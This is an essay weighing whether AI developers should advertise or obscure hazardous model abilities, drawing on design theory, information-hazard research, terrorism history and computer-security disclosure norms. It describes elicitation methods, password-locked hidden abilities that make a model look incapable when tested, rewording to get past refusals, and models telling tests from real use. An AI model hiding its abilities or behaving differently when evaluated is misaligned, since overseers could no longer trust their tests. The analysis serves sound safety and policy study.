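# Making AI capabilities discoverable while keeping hazardous abilities obscure

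## How users learn what a model can do and how an ability stays obscure

Someone who has never used a pocket calculator can see from its keys that it adds and divides but doesn't translate text. People usually reach a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, through a chat box, an empty field where they type a request, or prompt. They can enter a tax question, a half-finished poem, faulty code or a question about toxic chemicals, but nothing on the screen shows which of these the model handles well.

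An ability, or capability, is something a model can do given some input, whether or not anyone has yet got it to do so. Users have to find out for themselves what a model can do, though developers help with example prompts, feature buttons and product announcements. Some abilities are hazardous, and an example that helps a legitimate user may also give an idea to someone with harmful aims. People disagree about whether developers should leave such abilities unmentioned, restrict access to them or show them openly.

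### Discoverability

The chat box lacks the calculator's discoverability. Norman (2013), in *The Design of Everyday Things*, uses the word for whether people can "figure out what actions are possible and where and how to perform them". He describes a friend who got stuck between two rows of glass doors at a European post office. The doors worked, but they had no visible hinges or pillars, and the friend had drifted a little to one side and was pushing where they were hinged. Norman calls what a given person can do with an object an affordance, and the visible sign of it a signifier. He notes that affordances exist whether or not anyone can see them.

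In these terms, a chat assistant has a vast number of affordances and hardly any signifiers. Norman also stresses that an affordance is a relation between an object and a person, so a heavy chair affords lifting only to someone strong. The same is true of AI models, where one user may never manage to draw out an ability that another draws out in a minute.

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) compares ChatGPT with a calculator. A calculator has a fixed set of functions, accepts input in one form and gives the same answer each time. ChatGPT will rewrite an appliance's installation instructions for a five-year-old without a designer having to build that function. It accepts the request in any wording and may answer differently each time.

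Norman grants that complex devices need a manual or a teacher. A company can write a complete manual for a washing machine but not for a general-purpose model, because the list of functions has no natural end and the company doesn't know all of them. Shen, Lee and colleagues (2024), who worked on the assistant in an Adobe marketing platform, describe a growing gap between what such assistants can do and what their users know they can do in *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions*. They imagine a new employee who asks how the platform calculates a certain metric, gets a long explanation, and still doesn't know what to ask next. Measuring this gap for ordinary users would require usage data.

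### The gulf of envisioning

Older research on interfaces focused on the distance between what a person wants and the actions the machine permits, and the distance between what the machine puts out and what the person makes of it. A chat box nearly eliminates the first, because the person acts by typing what they want. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that this exposes a step designers had taken for granted, working out in enough detail what to ask for. They use the term "gulf of envisioning" for the remaining distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt written with foresight about how the model's abilities can produce a good result. They divide it into three gaps, all of which arise in their example of writing a toast for a friend called Taylor.

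Suppose the user types "Write a toast for Taylor" and nothing more. The model returns something serviceable that would suit any Taylor.

The *capability gap* is the difficulty of shaping a task into something the model can carry out well. A user who wants a retirement toast for Taylor, a best friend who plays golf, may have yet to decide how long it should run, what order it should follow and which stories to leave out. People are often bad at spelling out such steps, even for everyday tasks. The user may also not realise that the model could draft several versions in different moods, or ask for anecdotes before it starts. Subramonyam and colleagues judged that the example prompts then shown on ChatGPT's opening page began to narrow the gap, but that the tasks were too coarse for anyone to build a plan on.

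Once users have a plan, they still have to work out how to put it into words, a difficulty called the *instruction gap*. "Make it funny" and "make it heartfelt" lead to different toasts, as do "act as a best friend" and "act as an event emcee". Small changes of wording that a human helper would ignore can alter the output a good deal, and users mostly learn which ones matter by trial and error.

After the model writes the toast, the user has to judge it. A user who skipped the planning has no idea of a good toast to compare it with, so they cannot easily tell whether the model could do better, or how. This is the *intentionality gap*. Users also tend to polish the first version they see, even when a different starting point would have worked better.

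Min and Xia (2025), in *Feedforward in Generative AI*, attribute much of users' trouble learning what a model can do to timing, because most aids help users understand a result only after they have submitted the prompt. They sketch interfaces that would show an outline of the coming answer while the user is still typing, but they do not measure whether people do better with them.

The evidence for the gulf itself is similar. Subramonyam and colleagues base the concept on cognitive science and an analysis of existing tools, and they do not measure how wide each gap is or how fast it closes as models improve. A model that guesses well from a vague prompt, or asks a good clarifying question, narrows the instruction gap with no effort from the user, but it does much less for a person who never thought of asking. Someone who gets a poor answer to a poor prompt may also reasonably but wrongly conclude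 that the model lacks the ability.

### Elicitation, and what the makers do not know

Professional testers risk the same wrong conclusion, and they try to avoid it through elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability by whatever means. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, runs these attempts as experiments. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques. Testers can give the model tools such as a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, or write prompts that lead the model to break a task into parts. In more elaborate set-ups, they place the model inside a scaffold, which is software that runs it through repeated steps of action and correction, or have several copies criticise one another. Developers also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further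 on the task.

AISI cites research in which these elicitation methods improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times as much computing power for training. A skilled user can therefore make a model perform like a much more expensive one. AISI adds that elicitation is partly a craft and that a method that works on one model or task often works poorly on another, so nobody can be sure that a standard set of methods has revealed everything a model can do.

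A company may not know everything its own model can do, partly because developers do not install abilities one at a time. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, on security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model's skill at breaking into software arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. A company finds out about an ability it did not intend only if someone there thinks to look for it.

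A developer's test measures only what the developer's own prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget brought out. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats the result as a lower bound, which an outsider with better software, more computing power or different hunches can exceed. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI models, argues that a claim about what a model can do describes only a testing set-up if it omits how the testers elicited the ability. It cites a 2024 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the method of elicitation made a much larger difference than the version of the model on certain tasks requiring many steps. That finding is two years old and covers one family of tasks, so it can't be assumed to hold for all tasks.

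*The Elicitation Game* notes many cases in which people drew latent abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that tests cannot yet rule out that a model has a given harmful ability.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to fine-tune its models, optimise prompts and add helpful tools during testing, with resources scaled to those that likely attackers could muster. The reviewers scored that commitment at 75% and asked for more detail on the resources the company assumes attackers have. Thorough testing matters for a policy of silence because a developer can only choose to keep quiet about abilities it has found. The rest stay obscure by accident until somebody comes across them.

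### Out of sight and out of reach

An ability can fail to reach users in several ways. A simple test for telling them apart is to see what happens when someone who already knows about the ability asks for it directly.

| State of the ability | What a direct request produces | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented: no manual or help page mentions it | The model does the task | Obscurity |
| Never suggested: no example prompt, button or follow-up offer shows it | The model does the task | Obscurity |
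| Off by default: a setting turns it on | The model does the task once the user changes the setting | Obscurity |
| Refused | The model declines, or the service first wants proof of who is asking | Access barrier |
| Removed in training | The model tries and fails | Removal |

Norman made much the same distinction years before chat assistants, in a list of things that should be hard to use. The list includes secret doors, which the average person should not even know about, and security systems, which only authorised people should be able to operate. Unlike a bank vault, which can stand in full view of the street, a secret door protects nothing once someone has pointed it out.

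Some cases are hard to classify. A setting that any user can change only obscures an ability, but if the developer must approve the change, the setting is a barrier. A refusal that users can get around by rewording the request is still a barrier, though a weak one, because it is meant to stop people who know what they want. Removal is the hardest to confirm. To test elicitation methods, *The Elicitation Game* trained language models to have hidden abilities that a password reveals. When tested without the password, such a model looks just like one that never had the ability, so a developer that believes it has trained an ability out of a model may only have made it harder to reach.

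A developer can restrict access to a hazardous ability without keeping the ability obscure, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find complex software flaws and turn them into complete attacks. This was a primary reason the company gave the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it generally. It still published its findings about the ability.

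Arguments about obscuring an ability are often applied to restricting access, and vice versa. The objection that determined people will find an ability anyway applies to obscurity but not to identity checks. Critics who say that restrictions shut out honest researchers are objecting to barriers, since any researcher who asks can still use an obscure ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that the best case for restricting access is that the developer doesn't know what others might elicit from the model and so can't bound the danger. That may be right, but it doesn't support merely leaving an ability out of the manual, because the same outsiders can still use the model.

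### Three groups of users and one ability

The effect of either measure depends on the user. Legitimate users have ordinary or beneficial purposes. Opportunistic misusers would use an ability for harm if they noticed it and found it easy, but they do not search hard. Skilled adversaries have harmful aims and the expertise and patience to elicit abilities without help. Real people fall between these simplified types.

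Finding flaws in software is a good ability to follow through the three groups because it is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A program's owner can use a list of its weak points to repair it, and an intruder can use the same list to break in. Both can also make the same request, such as "Check this code for security flaws," which doesn't reveal their purpose.

A volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software might paste in a function and ask why it crashes, and the model fixes the crash. The model could also have searched the whole program for security holes, but she would learn this only by chance. The model may mention a hole, a help page may describe such a search, or a colleague may have tried it. She would benefit from the ability but has no particular reason to look for it. By contrast, Anthropic gave the organisations in Project Glasswing the model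 specifically so that they could find and patch flaws in code they control.

Suppose a former employee has a grudge and a little programming knowledge, but doesn't run experiments on language models. He might learn of the ability from a headline, an example prompt on the opening screen, or an offer the assistant adds to an unrelated answer, and then try it on his old employer's website. He may drop the idea if the model refuses, but he might never have had it if he hadn't noticed the ability.

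An amateur who notices a model's hacking ability can probably do more with it now than before. CyberScoop, a computer security news outlet, reported that in AISI's tests Mythos Preview raised the limit of what technical non-experts and apprentice-level users could do, and narrowed the gap in hacking skill between them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes those tests, which were hacking challenges and simulated attacks. They measured the model's performance and did not record what an amateur can achieve with it.

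A skilled adversary can discover a model's abilities without any publicity about them. She suspects that a model good at writing code is also good at breaking it, so she gives the model a copy of the target program and a place to run it, has it make hundreds of attempts, and discards the false alarms. AISI separates malicious actors by their technical skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field and the computing power they can pay for, and she has plenty of all three. Knowledge of the field may matter most. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that Mythos Preview, used out of the box, is probably weakest on systems such as older embedded systems, the small computers built into other equipment. An attacker who has worked in such a field could supply what the model lacks and probe systems that Anthropic's own engineers don't know well enough to audit.

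## The case that leaving hazardous abilities unadvertised slows misuse

People who favour keeping quiet about hazardous abilities think that many potential misusers, like the former employee with a grudge, need something to give them the idea. Their arguments draw on work that predates today's chat assistants, about dangerous knowledge in general and biological weapons in particular.

### Data, ideas and attention

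In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that the spread of true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classifies these hazards partly by the kind of information people share. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without such details. A trained person who hears that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the details, and if they learn that somebody has built one, they know the effort can succeed.

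An *attention hazard* can arise even when the idea and the data are already published. Someone who wants to do harm must choose among countless methods, which Bostrom calls a "vast search task". Anyone who singles out a potent method shortens that search. Defenders can do this by accident, since the better they focus public discussion on their worst weaknesses, the more an enemy can learn from it.

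An AI model can create data, idea and attention hazards. Working code that it writes for breaking into a program is a data hazard. The news that models can write such code is an idea hazard, and a button marked "Find security flaws" is an attention hazard because it alerts people who missed or forgot the news. Leaving out the button doesn't remove the data hazard, so the case for obscurity depends on the other two. Bostrom explains how either could lead to harm, but he set out only to catalogue the hazards and doesn't estimate how common or serious they are.

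### When to withhold

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that whether to withhold information should depend on who is likely to misuse it. If the likely misusers are few and highly sophisticated, scientists can share easily discovered hazards widely, because those people already know them or soon will, and everyone else benefits. If they are many and unsophisticated, publicizing even an easily discovered hazard is risky, because many of them would never have discovered it alone.

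Lewis and colleagues also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. Giving away one piece matters less when many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to give away. That piece may be practical know-how that specialists seldom write down. By this standard, a developer gives away little by mentioning that its model can summarise a microbiology textbook, but more by mentioning that it can work out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing.

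Lewis and colleagues place "security by obscurity" between full openness and secrecy. Scientists can decline to point out a misuse that others could infer from a discovery, or write in jargon that professionals read easily and outsiders don't. Declining to point out a misuse is the closest match to leaving an ability off an AI assistant's opening screen. Lewis and colleagues warn that security by obscurity has drawbacks and may not last as science becomes more accessible. Jargon, for example, is less of a barrier when an assistant will explain any passage on request.

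### The Zawahiri memo

The best-known evidence that publicity can give an adversary an idea is a message by Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, found it on one of two computers he bought while covering the war in Afghanistan. According to ArtsJournal (2004), a thief had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul on 12 November 2001, the night before the city fell.

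The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces much of the message from Cullison's 2004 *Atlantic* article. Zawahiri sent the message on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atef, who led al-Qaeda's military committee, to report on a book he had been reading. He says that despite the extreme danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda became aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how simply people could make them from easily available materials. He adds that germ weapons are as destructive as nuclear ones and hard to defend against. He asks for a list of scientific articles and books, and recommends finding a specialist as the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. The programme began the next month, under the code name "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

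The usual paraphrase is thus fair to the wording, but it is less clear which warnings Zawahiri meant. The Combating Terrorism Center's article suggests that he was "possibly" referring to William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. George Tenet, a former CIA director, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, though both could have played a part.

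In a private memo, an al-Qaeda leader told a colleague that their side had overlooked a class of weapons until its enemies publicly expressed concern about them. This is good evidence that drawing attention to a dangerous capability can alert even a committed adversary to it.

Zawahiri's memo can't show what al-Qaeda would have done without the warnings. He was arguing for a project, and the enemy's fear of a weapon is a persuasive reason to want it. His claim of earlier ignorance is also hard to take literally, because the Combating Terrorism Center's article reports that al-Qaeda's structure, formalised in the early 1990s, already included a committee for weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, adds that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. The warnings more likely steered an existing ambition towards biological weapons than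 created it. One memo also can't show how many other groups heard the same warnings and did nothing.

Lewis and colleagues write that American concern prompted al-Qaeda to start its biological programme, which is a stronger claim than the memo supports. They also write that Japan inferred from the Geneva Protocol's repudiation of biological weapons that Western powers thought them useful, and that this inspired the Japanese programme of the Second World War. If they are right about Japan, a public warning can prompt a state to pursue a weapon too. But few people would conclude that the ban was a mistake, so an attention hazard alone can't settle whether to speak.

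Al-Qaeda's programme went badly once it began. Its first recruit, the Pakistani microbiologist Rauf Ahmed, wrote that he could not obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, who had a bachelor's degree in science, took over but had to abandon his laboratory after the American-led invasion in October 2001. Harmouch writes that the two men obtained anthrax strains, which conflicts with the Combating Terrorism Center article's description of Ahmed's letters. On either account, al-Qaeda got the idea from the warnings but still had nearly all the work to do.

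### The argument from lost attempts

Supporters of silence point out that misuse takes several steps. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model has to think of the ability, believe that it works, find out how to get it, and persist when the first tries fail. Some people drop out at each step. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* describes a US National Academies framework for synthetic biology that similarly helps assessors identify bottlenecks and barriers.

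What terrorists believe about a method matters because they tend to avoid methods that might not work. Peter Bergen, writing in the terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel* (2026), collects judgements from several scholars that terrorists favour accessible, reliable technology and are better at adopting it than at pioneering it. Terrorists therefore need to see something work before they commit to it. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises researchers who find a gap in the screening of DNA orders not to prove it by making something biological, because a practical demonstration may add to the information hazard. A developer's video of its model breaking into a test server would also be a practical demonstration.

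An example prompt on an opening screen can remove the first three steps, because it names the ability, implies that it works and supplies the wording. The invented figures below show how much difference that could make among 1,000 opportunists and 10 skilled adversaries.

| Share who get past each step | Opportunists, advertised | Opportunists, unadvertised | Skilled, advertised | Skilled, unadvertised |
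|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think of the ability | 50% | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| Believe it works | 80% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Find how to get it | 50% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Persist | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| People who carry on to an attempt | 100 | 5 | about 8 | between 6 and 7 |

Leaving a hazardous ability unadvertised stops 95 of the 100 opportunists but only one or two of the skilled adversaries. Total harm would fall by almost nine-tenths if every attempt did equal harm, but by only a little over a quarter if a skilled adversary did a hundred times as much harm as an opportunist.

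The calculation probably overstates how much leaving an ability unadvertised slows misuse, because it assumes that the people who reach each later step are no more determined than those who dropped out. But someone who thinks of an unadvertised ability on their own is likely to be more curious and stubborn than average, and so more likely to get through the remaining steps.

It also assumes that people search alone, but one person who gets through all the steps can lead others past most of them. Bergen cites interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of Islamic State had trained the group in person to use AI.

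Someone who gives up on one method may also turn to another. The Intercept's *Al Qaeda Files Bin Laden Documents Reveal Struggling Organization* (2015) quotes a letter in which an operative who lacked materials and weapons proposed using knives, fuel and cars instead. Simpler methods do not always kill fewer people. Bergen notes that Omar Mateen, a gunman with no training from a terrorist group, killed 49 people in Orlando in 2016. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, and the FBI held Bruce Ivins, a leading biological weapons researcher, solely responsible for them. Diverting someone from a hazardous ability prevents much harm only if that ability would have made them more dangerous than the alternatives.

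### Why small inconveniences stop opportunists

Leaving a hazardous ability unadvertised makes it slightly harder to find and its success less certain. A simple model shows why that could matter a great deal to some people and hardly at all to others. Suppose a person tries something only when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance they give it of working, *v* is how much they value success, and *c* is the trouble of trying. Not advertising the ability lowers *p* and raises *c*.

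An opportunist's *v* is small. The former employee would enjoy seeing his old firm's website go down, but perhaps not enough to spend an evening on failed prompts, and by the next day he may have cooled off. A criminal group that expects a large ransom can spend a month on failed prompts and still profit. Zawahiri also persisted, replacing his first scientist when the work stalled. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center says he ran the anthrax project personally while al-Qaeda was also seeking nuclear weapons.

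Supporters can accept Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and still think obscurity helps against people who aren't trying very hard. It should help most where casual misusers do most of the damage, as with the sexualised images of real people that users made with xAI's assistant Grok. It should help least with anthrax, where a casual misuser would fail anyway. This argument is based on incentives, though, and terrorism records are a poor test of it because they mostly cover people who were committed enough to leave a trace.

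### A disclosure cannot be withdrawn

A developer that keeps quiet about an ability can still announce it later. If it announces the ability now and regrets it, it can delete any example prompts it published, but users will already have copied and shared them. When a developer is unsure how dangerous an ability is, waiting gives it time to run more tests or warn the people at risk before deciding whether to announce it.

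Trying to take information back can make things worse. Lewis and colleagues argue that a public row over whether scientists should have released information spreads it further and reveals to bad actors which methods experts fear most. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta how his laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious in a mammal model. An American advisory board later recommended against publishing his paper and a related one, and a moratorium and many high-level government meetings followed. By then the central result was public and had become much more famous. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

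Lewis and colleagues also note that information can grow more dangerous as techniques become cheaper. The same could happen with information about an AI ability, because an example prompt that gives a useless result today may work on next year's model, and people will still remember the prompt.

The asymmetry has limits. An outsider can find the ability and post about it at any time, so the developer doesn't fully control when the silence ends. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that what is hidden is valuable, so silence works best when nobody can tell that it is deliberate. Even if the developer later discloses the ability, people will have missed out on its help in the meantime.

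### Legitimate users drop out too

The volunteer who maintains free software has to think of the ability, believe the AI has it and find it, just as a misuser does. She may be more likely to give up than the former employee, because she isn't trying to cause harm. If leaving an ability unadvertised stops most casual misusers, it presumably stops most casual legitimate users too, and there are far more of them.

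Supporters reply that the two losses differ in size. A legitimate user who misses an ability usually loses some time or settles for a poorer result, and can discover the ability later. A successful misuse may injure many people who had no say. Lewis and colleagues similarly argue that uncertainty is a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard usually has worse consequences than overestimating it.

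Examples from Lewis and colleagues suggest that the case for leaving hazardous abilities unadvertised is strong when misuse could be catastrophic. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to mousepox produced a virus that killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could do the same to smallpox, a related virus. Lewis and colleagues think the worst outcome there threatens civilisation, so the reasons for disclosure may have to be stronger.

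In 2013 scientists announced what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, type H, and reported that existing antitoxins could not neutralise it. They withheld its genetic sequence, which also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the earlier findings on the sequence and the antitoxins. The worst outcome looked more like a new terror weapon than a global catastrophe, so Lewis and colleagues think the balance in this case may have favoured at least limited disclosure.

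The botulinum case weakens the reply for any ability that defenders need, because the users who never learn of the ability may be the ones who would have used it to reduce harm. For example, if the volunteer doesn't know that a model can search her program for security holes, they stay open to anyone who knows to use a model to find them.

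## The case that obscurity protects little and burdens ordinary users

Opponents of keeping hazardous abilities obscure take most of their arguments from computer security, where specialists criticize reliance on attackers' ignorance of how a system works as "security by obscurity." They learned to distrust this approach from long experience, first with ciphers and then with software.

### From ciphers to open design

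In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves indefinitely. The second is that the system must not require secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, code dictionaries and machines, which an army has to give to many people. The key, such as a word two correspondents agree on, still stays secret, and they can change it whenever they like.

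Kerckhoffs objected to secret systems on practical grounds. The more officers carry a secret dictionary, the more likely one of them is to lose it in battle, so the army ends up reserving ciphers for its commanders-in-chief. He wanted military schools to teach the method openly, even if neighbouring countries copied it. He thought officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the blunders that reveal the key to even a good cipher.

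He also thought that French experts trusted weak ciphers because hardly anyone did serious work on breaking them. During the Russo-Turkish war, a coded telegram reached the war ministry while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked a staff officer to decipher the telegram without it. The officer succeeded within hours.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon started from Kerckhoffs' rule, assuming that "the enemy knows the system being used", a phrase now called Shannon's maxim. He considered this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, because users must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

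Shannon also pointed out that an enemy who can't tell which of three types of cipher produced a message can treat the type as part of the key. Hiding the type therefore only triples the possibilities. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, already has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. A large number of keys doesn't make a cipher strong by itself, but hiding the method adds very little to its strength.

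In 1975 two computer scientists at MIT applied the same rule to computers. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called it the principle of open design. Protection should depend on keys or passwords, which people can guard fairly easily, and not on attackers' ignorance of the design. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces the passage for a university course in computer security. It gives three reasons:

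- Reviewers can look for mistakes without the review itself putting the system at risk.
- Sceptical users can check that the system is good enough for their purposes.
- Nobody can realistically keep the design of a widely distributed system secret.

A footnote describes dissenters, especially people used to military security, who agreed that a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance but would still have kept its design secret. They thought secrecy might make breaking in harder, particularly by raising the risk of detection.

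### What Hall, Mundahl and Park object to

In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) look for lessons for AI in this history. They grant the dissenters' point that if a company builds in the best protections available and also keeps the design secret, attacks may be harder because attackers must first work out what they are attacking.

Critics object to making secrecy the main protection because this is risky and can make people feel safer than they are. They also argue that secrecy makes systems worse over time, since outsiders can't find the faults and other designers can't learn to avoid them. They consider the vulnerability to be the flaw itself rather than any published attack, so a company that hides a flawed system still leaves it open to anyone who finds the flaw independently.

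Hall and colleagues favour coordinated vulnerability disclosure over publishing everything at once. The finder of a flaw tells the maker privately, waits while the maker prepares a fix, and then tells the public. Software companies took decades to accept this, and many first responded to reports with legal threats. Hall and colleagues see AI companies repeating the pattern, because the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws.

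They mostly discuss how companies build AI systems, including the training data and methods. Opponents of obscurity need a few more arguments to conclude from this that an assistant should show its users a hazardous ability.

### From hidden designs to hidden abilities

The argument starts from the premise that a model has an ability whether or not the developer announces it. Shannon held that a cipher's designer should assume the enemy knows the method, and the same reasoning applies here. Someone who wants to misuse a model that writes code can list its likely abilities in an afternoon and try them one by one, so the secret is easy to guess. Once it gets out, the developer can't replace it the way two correspondents can replace a stolen key.

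This is a good reason not to rely on silence to stop a skilled adversary, but a weaker one for the former employee with a grudge, who never writes the list.

Defenders also cannot prepare for an ability they have not heard of. Suppose a model can hold a phone conversation well enough to pass as a particular bank customer. If the bank's fraud department doesn't know this, its staff will go on treating a familiar manner and a few personal details as proof of identity. Criminals who discover the ability can exploit this until the losses reveal what is happening. This matters even if only a few criminals find the ability, because those few meet no resistance.

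Obscurity also burdens some users more than others. A programmer who enjoys experimenting will find many of a model's unadvertised abilities. Someone who opens the assistant once a month depends much more on what the screen shows, and may never think to ask for anything else. Obscurity therefore favors people who are skilled and persistent at searching, and those traits tell us little about their intentions. Kerckhoffs made a similar complaint that secret methods kept ciphers from the junior officers who needed them.

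Hall and colleagues describe an older dispute over dual-use tools such as encrypted messaging and Tor, which lets people browse the internet anonymously. Criminals use both, but security researchers overwhelmingly supported developing them because the same functions protect dissidents, journalists and victims. Those people benefit only if they know the tools exist. Hiding an AI ability burdens ordinary users more when the ability has more legitimate uses. Hiding a model's skill at finding security holes puts a considerable burden on volunteers who maintain free software, but hiding an ability with almost no innocent use would barely affect ordinary users.

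### Christiano's argument for sharing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) at the request of ARC Evals, a testing team he had helped start that later became METR. He argued that the team should share its test tasks, its results and its detailed impressions of what models did well or badly. He even favored sharing small improvements to agents (systems that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps) when testers could not easily separate these from the results.

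Christiano thought that most of the risk over the next few years came from AI taking people by surprise. A developer that underestimates its model may guard it too lightly against theft. It may also trust its tests because it wrongly believes the model can't tell them from real use. He expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. He guessed that realistic improvements in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.

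He conceded that sharing could speed up AI progress in two ways. People who learn that models are better than they thought may invest more in them, and researchers who understand models' weaknesses better may improve the models faster. He still put the benefits of sharing at 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress, which he called a wild guess. The ratio is high partly because early investment uses up easy improvements. He estimated that speeding up AI by a day now through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to nine-tenths of a day. He considered the later time more valuable because people would by then be studying more dangerous systems and governments would be paying more attention.

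Published findings also mostly inform outsiders. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, so the companies pushing hardest for progress learn the least from a published test.

Christiano was writing mostly about AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control, and his ratio leaves out the harm from people who read about an ability and misuse it. His point about outsiders also applies to those people. A legislator would learn a lot from a plain account of what a model can do, and the former employee would learn just as much.

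Christiano argues that neither speaking nor waiting is safe by default, since limiting public understanding could itself lead to catastrophe. This counters the claim that a developer in doubt should wait because it can always speak later. He also says his post isn't a complete or convincing argument, and that many of its intended readers would disagree.

### How a system works and what it can do

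Most of the security tradition concerns how a system works. When Kerckhoffs wrote, every general in Europe knew that armies sent messages in cipher, and the question was whether the enemy could also know the method. Shannon set aside "concealment systems" such as invisible ink, which hide the existence of a message. He considered them primarily a psychological problem. Leaving an ability off an assistant's opening screen is closer to using invisible ink than a cipher, because it works only while nobody thinks to look. We therefore can't use Shannon's maxim to determine whether it works on people who aren't looking.

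Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a protected object as a data structure that others know exists but can reach only through the software that manages it. An unadvertised ability is the reverse, since few people know about it but anyone who does can use it. A developer following their approach would disclose that the ability exists and control who could use it. The principle of open design therefore supports access barriers over obscurity, but it gives no reason to make every ability available to everyone.

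Even openness about how an AI system works can have a drawback that Hall and colleagues do not find in ordinary security. Developers often train and guard models with numerical measures that stand in for what they want. If they publish such a measure, people may learn to satisfy it without meeting its purpose.

Vulnerability disclosure is a closer parallel to announcing what an AI system can do. For example, readers of a notice might learn that a program sends its password file to anyone who makes a certain request. Announcing a hazardous ability also shows people what they can make a system do, but software companies can usually fix the flaw described in a notice.

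### When nobody can issue a patch

The main weakness of the analogy with computer security is that biological vulnerabilities are harder to fix. In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, Kaufman (2023) warns people from computer security that the secrecy in his part of biosecurity will feel strange to them, and then defends it. Computer security researchers may keep a flaw quiet for about 90 days and then publish the details. The delay gives the vendor time to repair its product, and publication helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. Users also have fairly cheap ways to protect themselves. Biology has no vendor, a specific fix can take years, and a general one may be impossible.

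Kaufman asks readers to imagine a world full of driverless cars and robot surgeons in which computer security never developed as a field. The original programmers have moved on, and nobody remembers how the systems work. The systems survive because the people able to attack them would rather do other things. Publishing flaws in that world, as is customary today, would go badly, and he thinks biology is in much the same position. He regrets the need for silence, since people could work faster and set priorities more easily if they could discuss what worries them most.

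AI abilities can be only partly patched. A developer can train its model to refuse a request, or withdraw access to the model, but this doesn't fix whatever the model could help someone attack, and other companies' models may have the same ability. If a model finds a hole in a program, the program's maker can usually close it. Defending against a new kind of telephone fraud takes longer, because banks have to revise their procedures and customers have to unlearn habits. A newly known way to make a pathogen more dangerous might call for a vaccine that nobody has developed. The case against obscurity is therefore strongest for software and weakest for biology.

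Opponents of obscurity reply that early notice is useful even when no fix exists, because it gives people time to reduce their exposure. Hall and colleagues' history of anonymisation supports this argument. Companies and governments used to remove names from sensitive records and publish the rest, assuming nobody could identify the people in them. Around the 2000s, researchers identified people in data from AOL, Netflix and population registers. Others had warned of this danger well before, but organisations took it seriously only after these demonstrations.

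No method of anonymisation proved perfect, so there was no complete fix. Organisations instead seem to have become less willing to publish data that would do damage if someone identified the people in it. Researchers also developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for weighing the usefulness of released information against the risk to individuals. These changes could not recall records already published, but they protected people whose records might have been published later. A bank could likewise stop accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity before anyone had a reliable way to detect an imitation.

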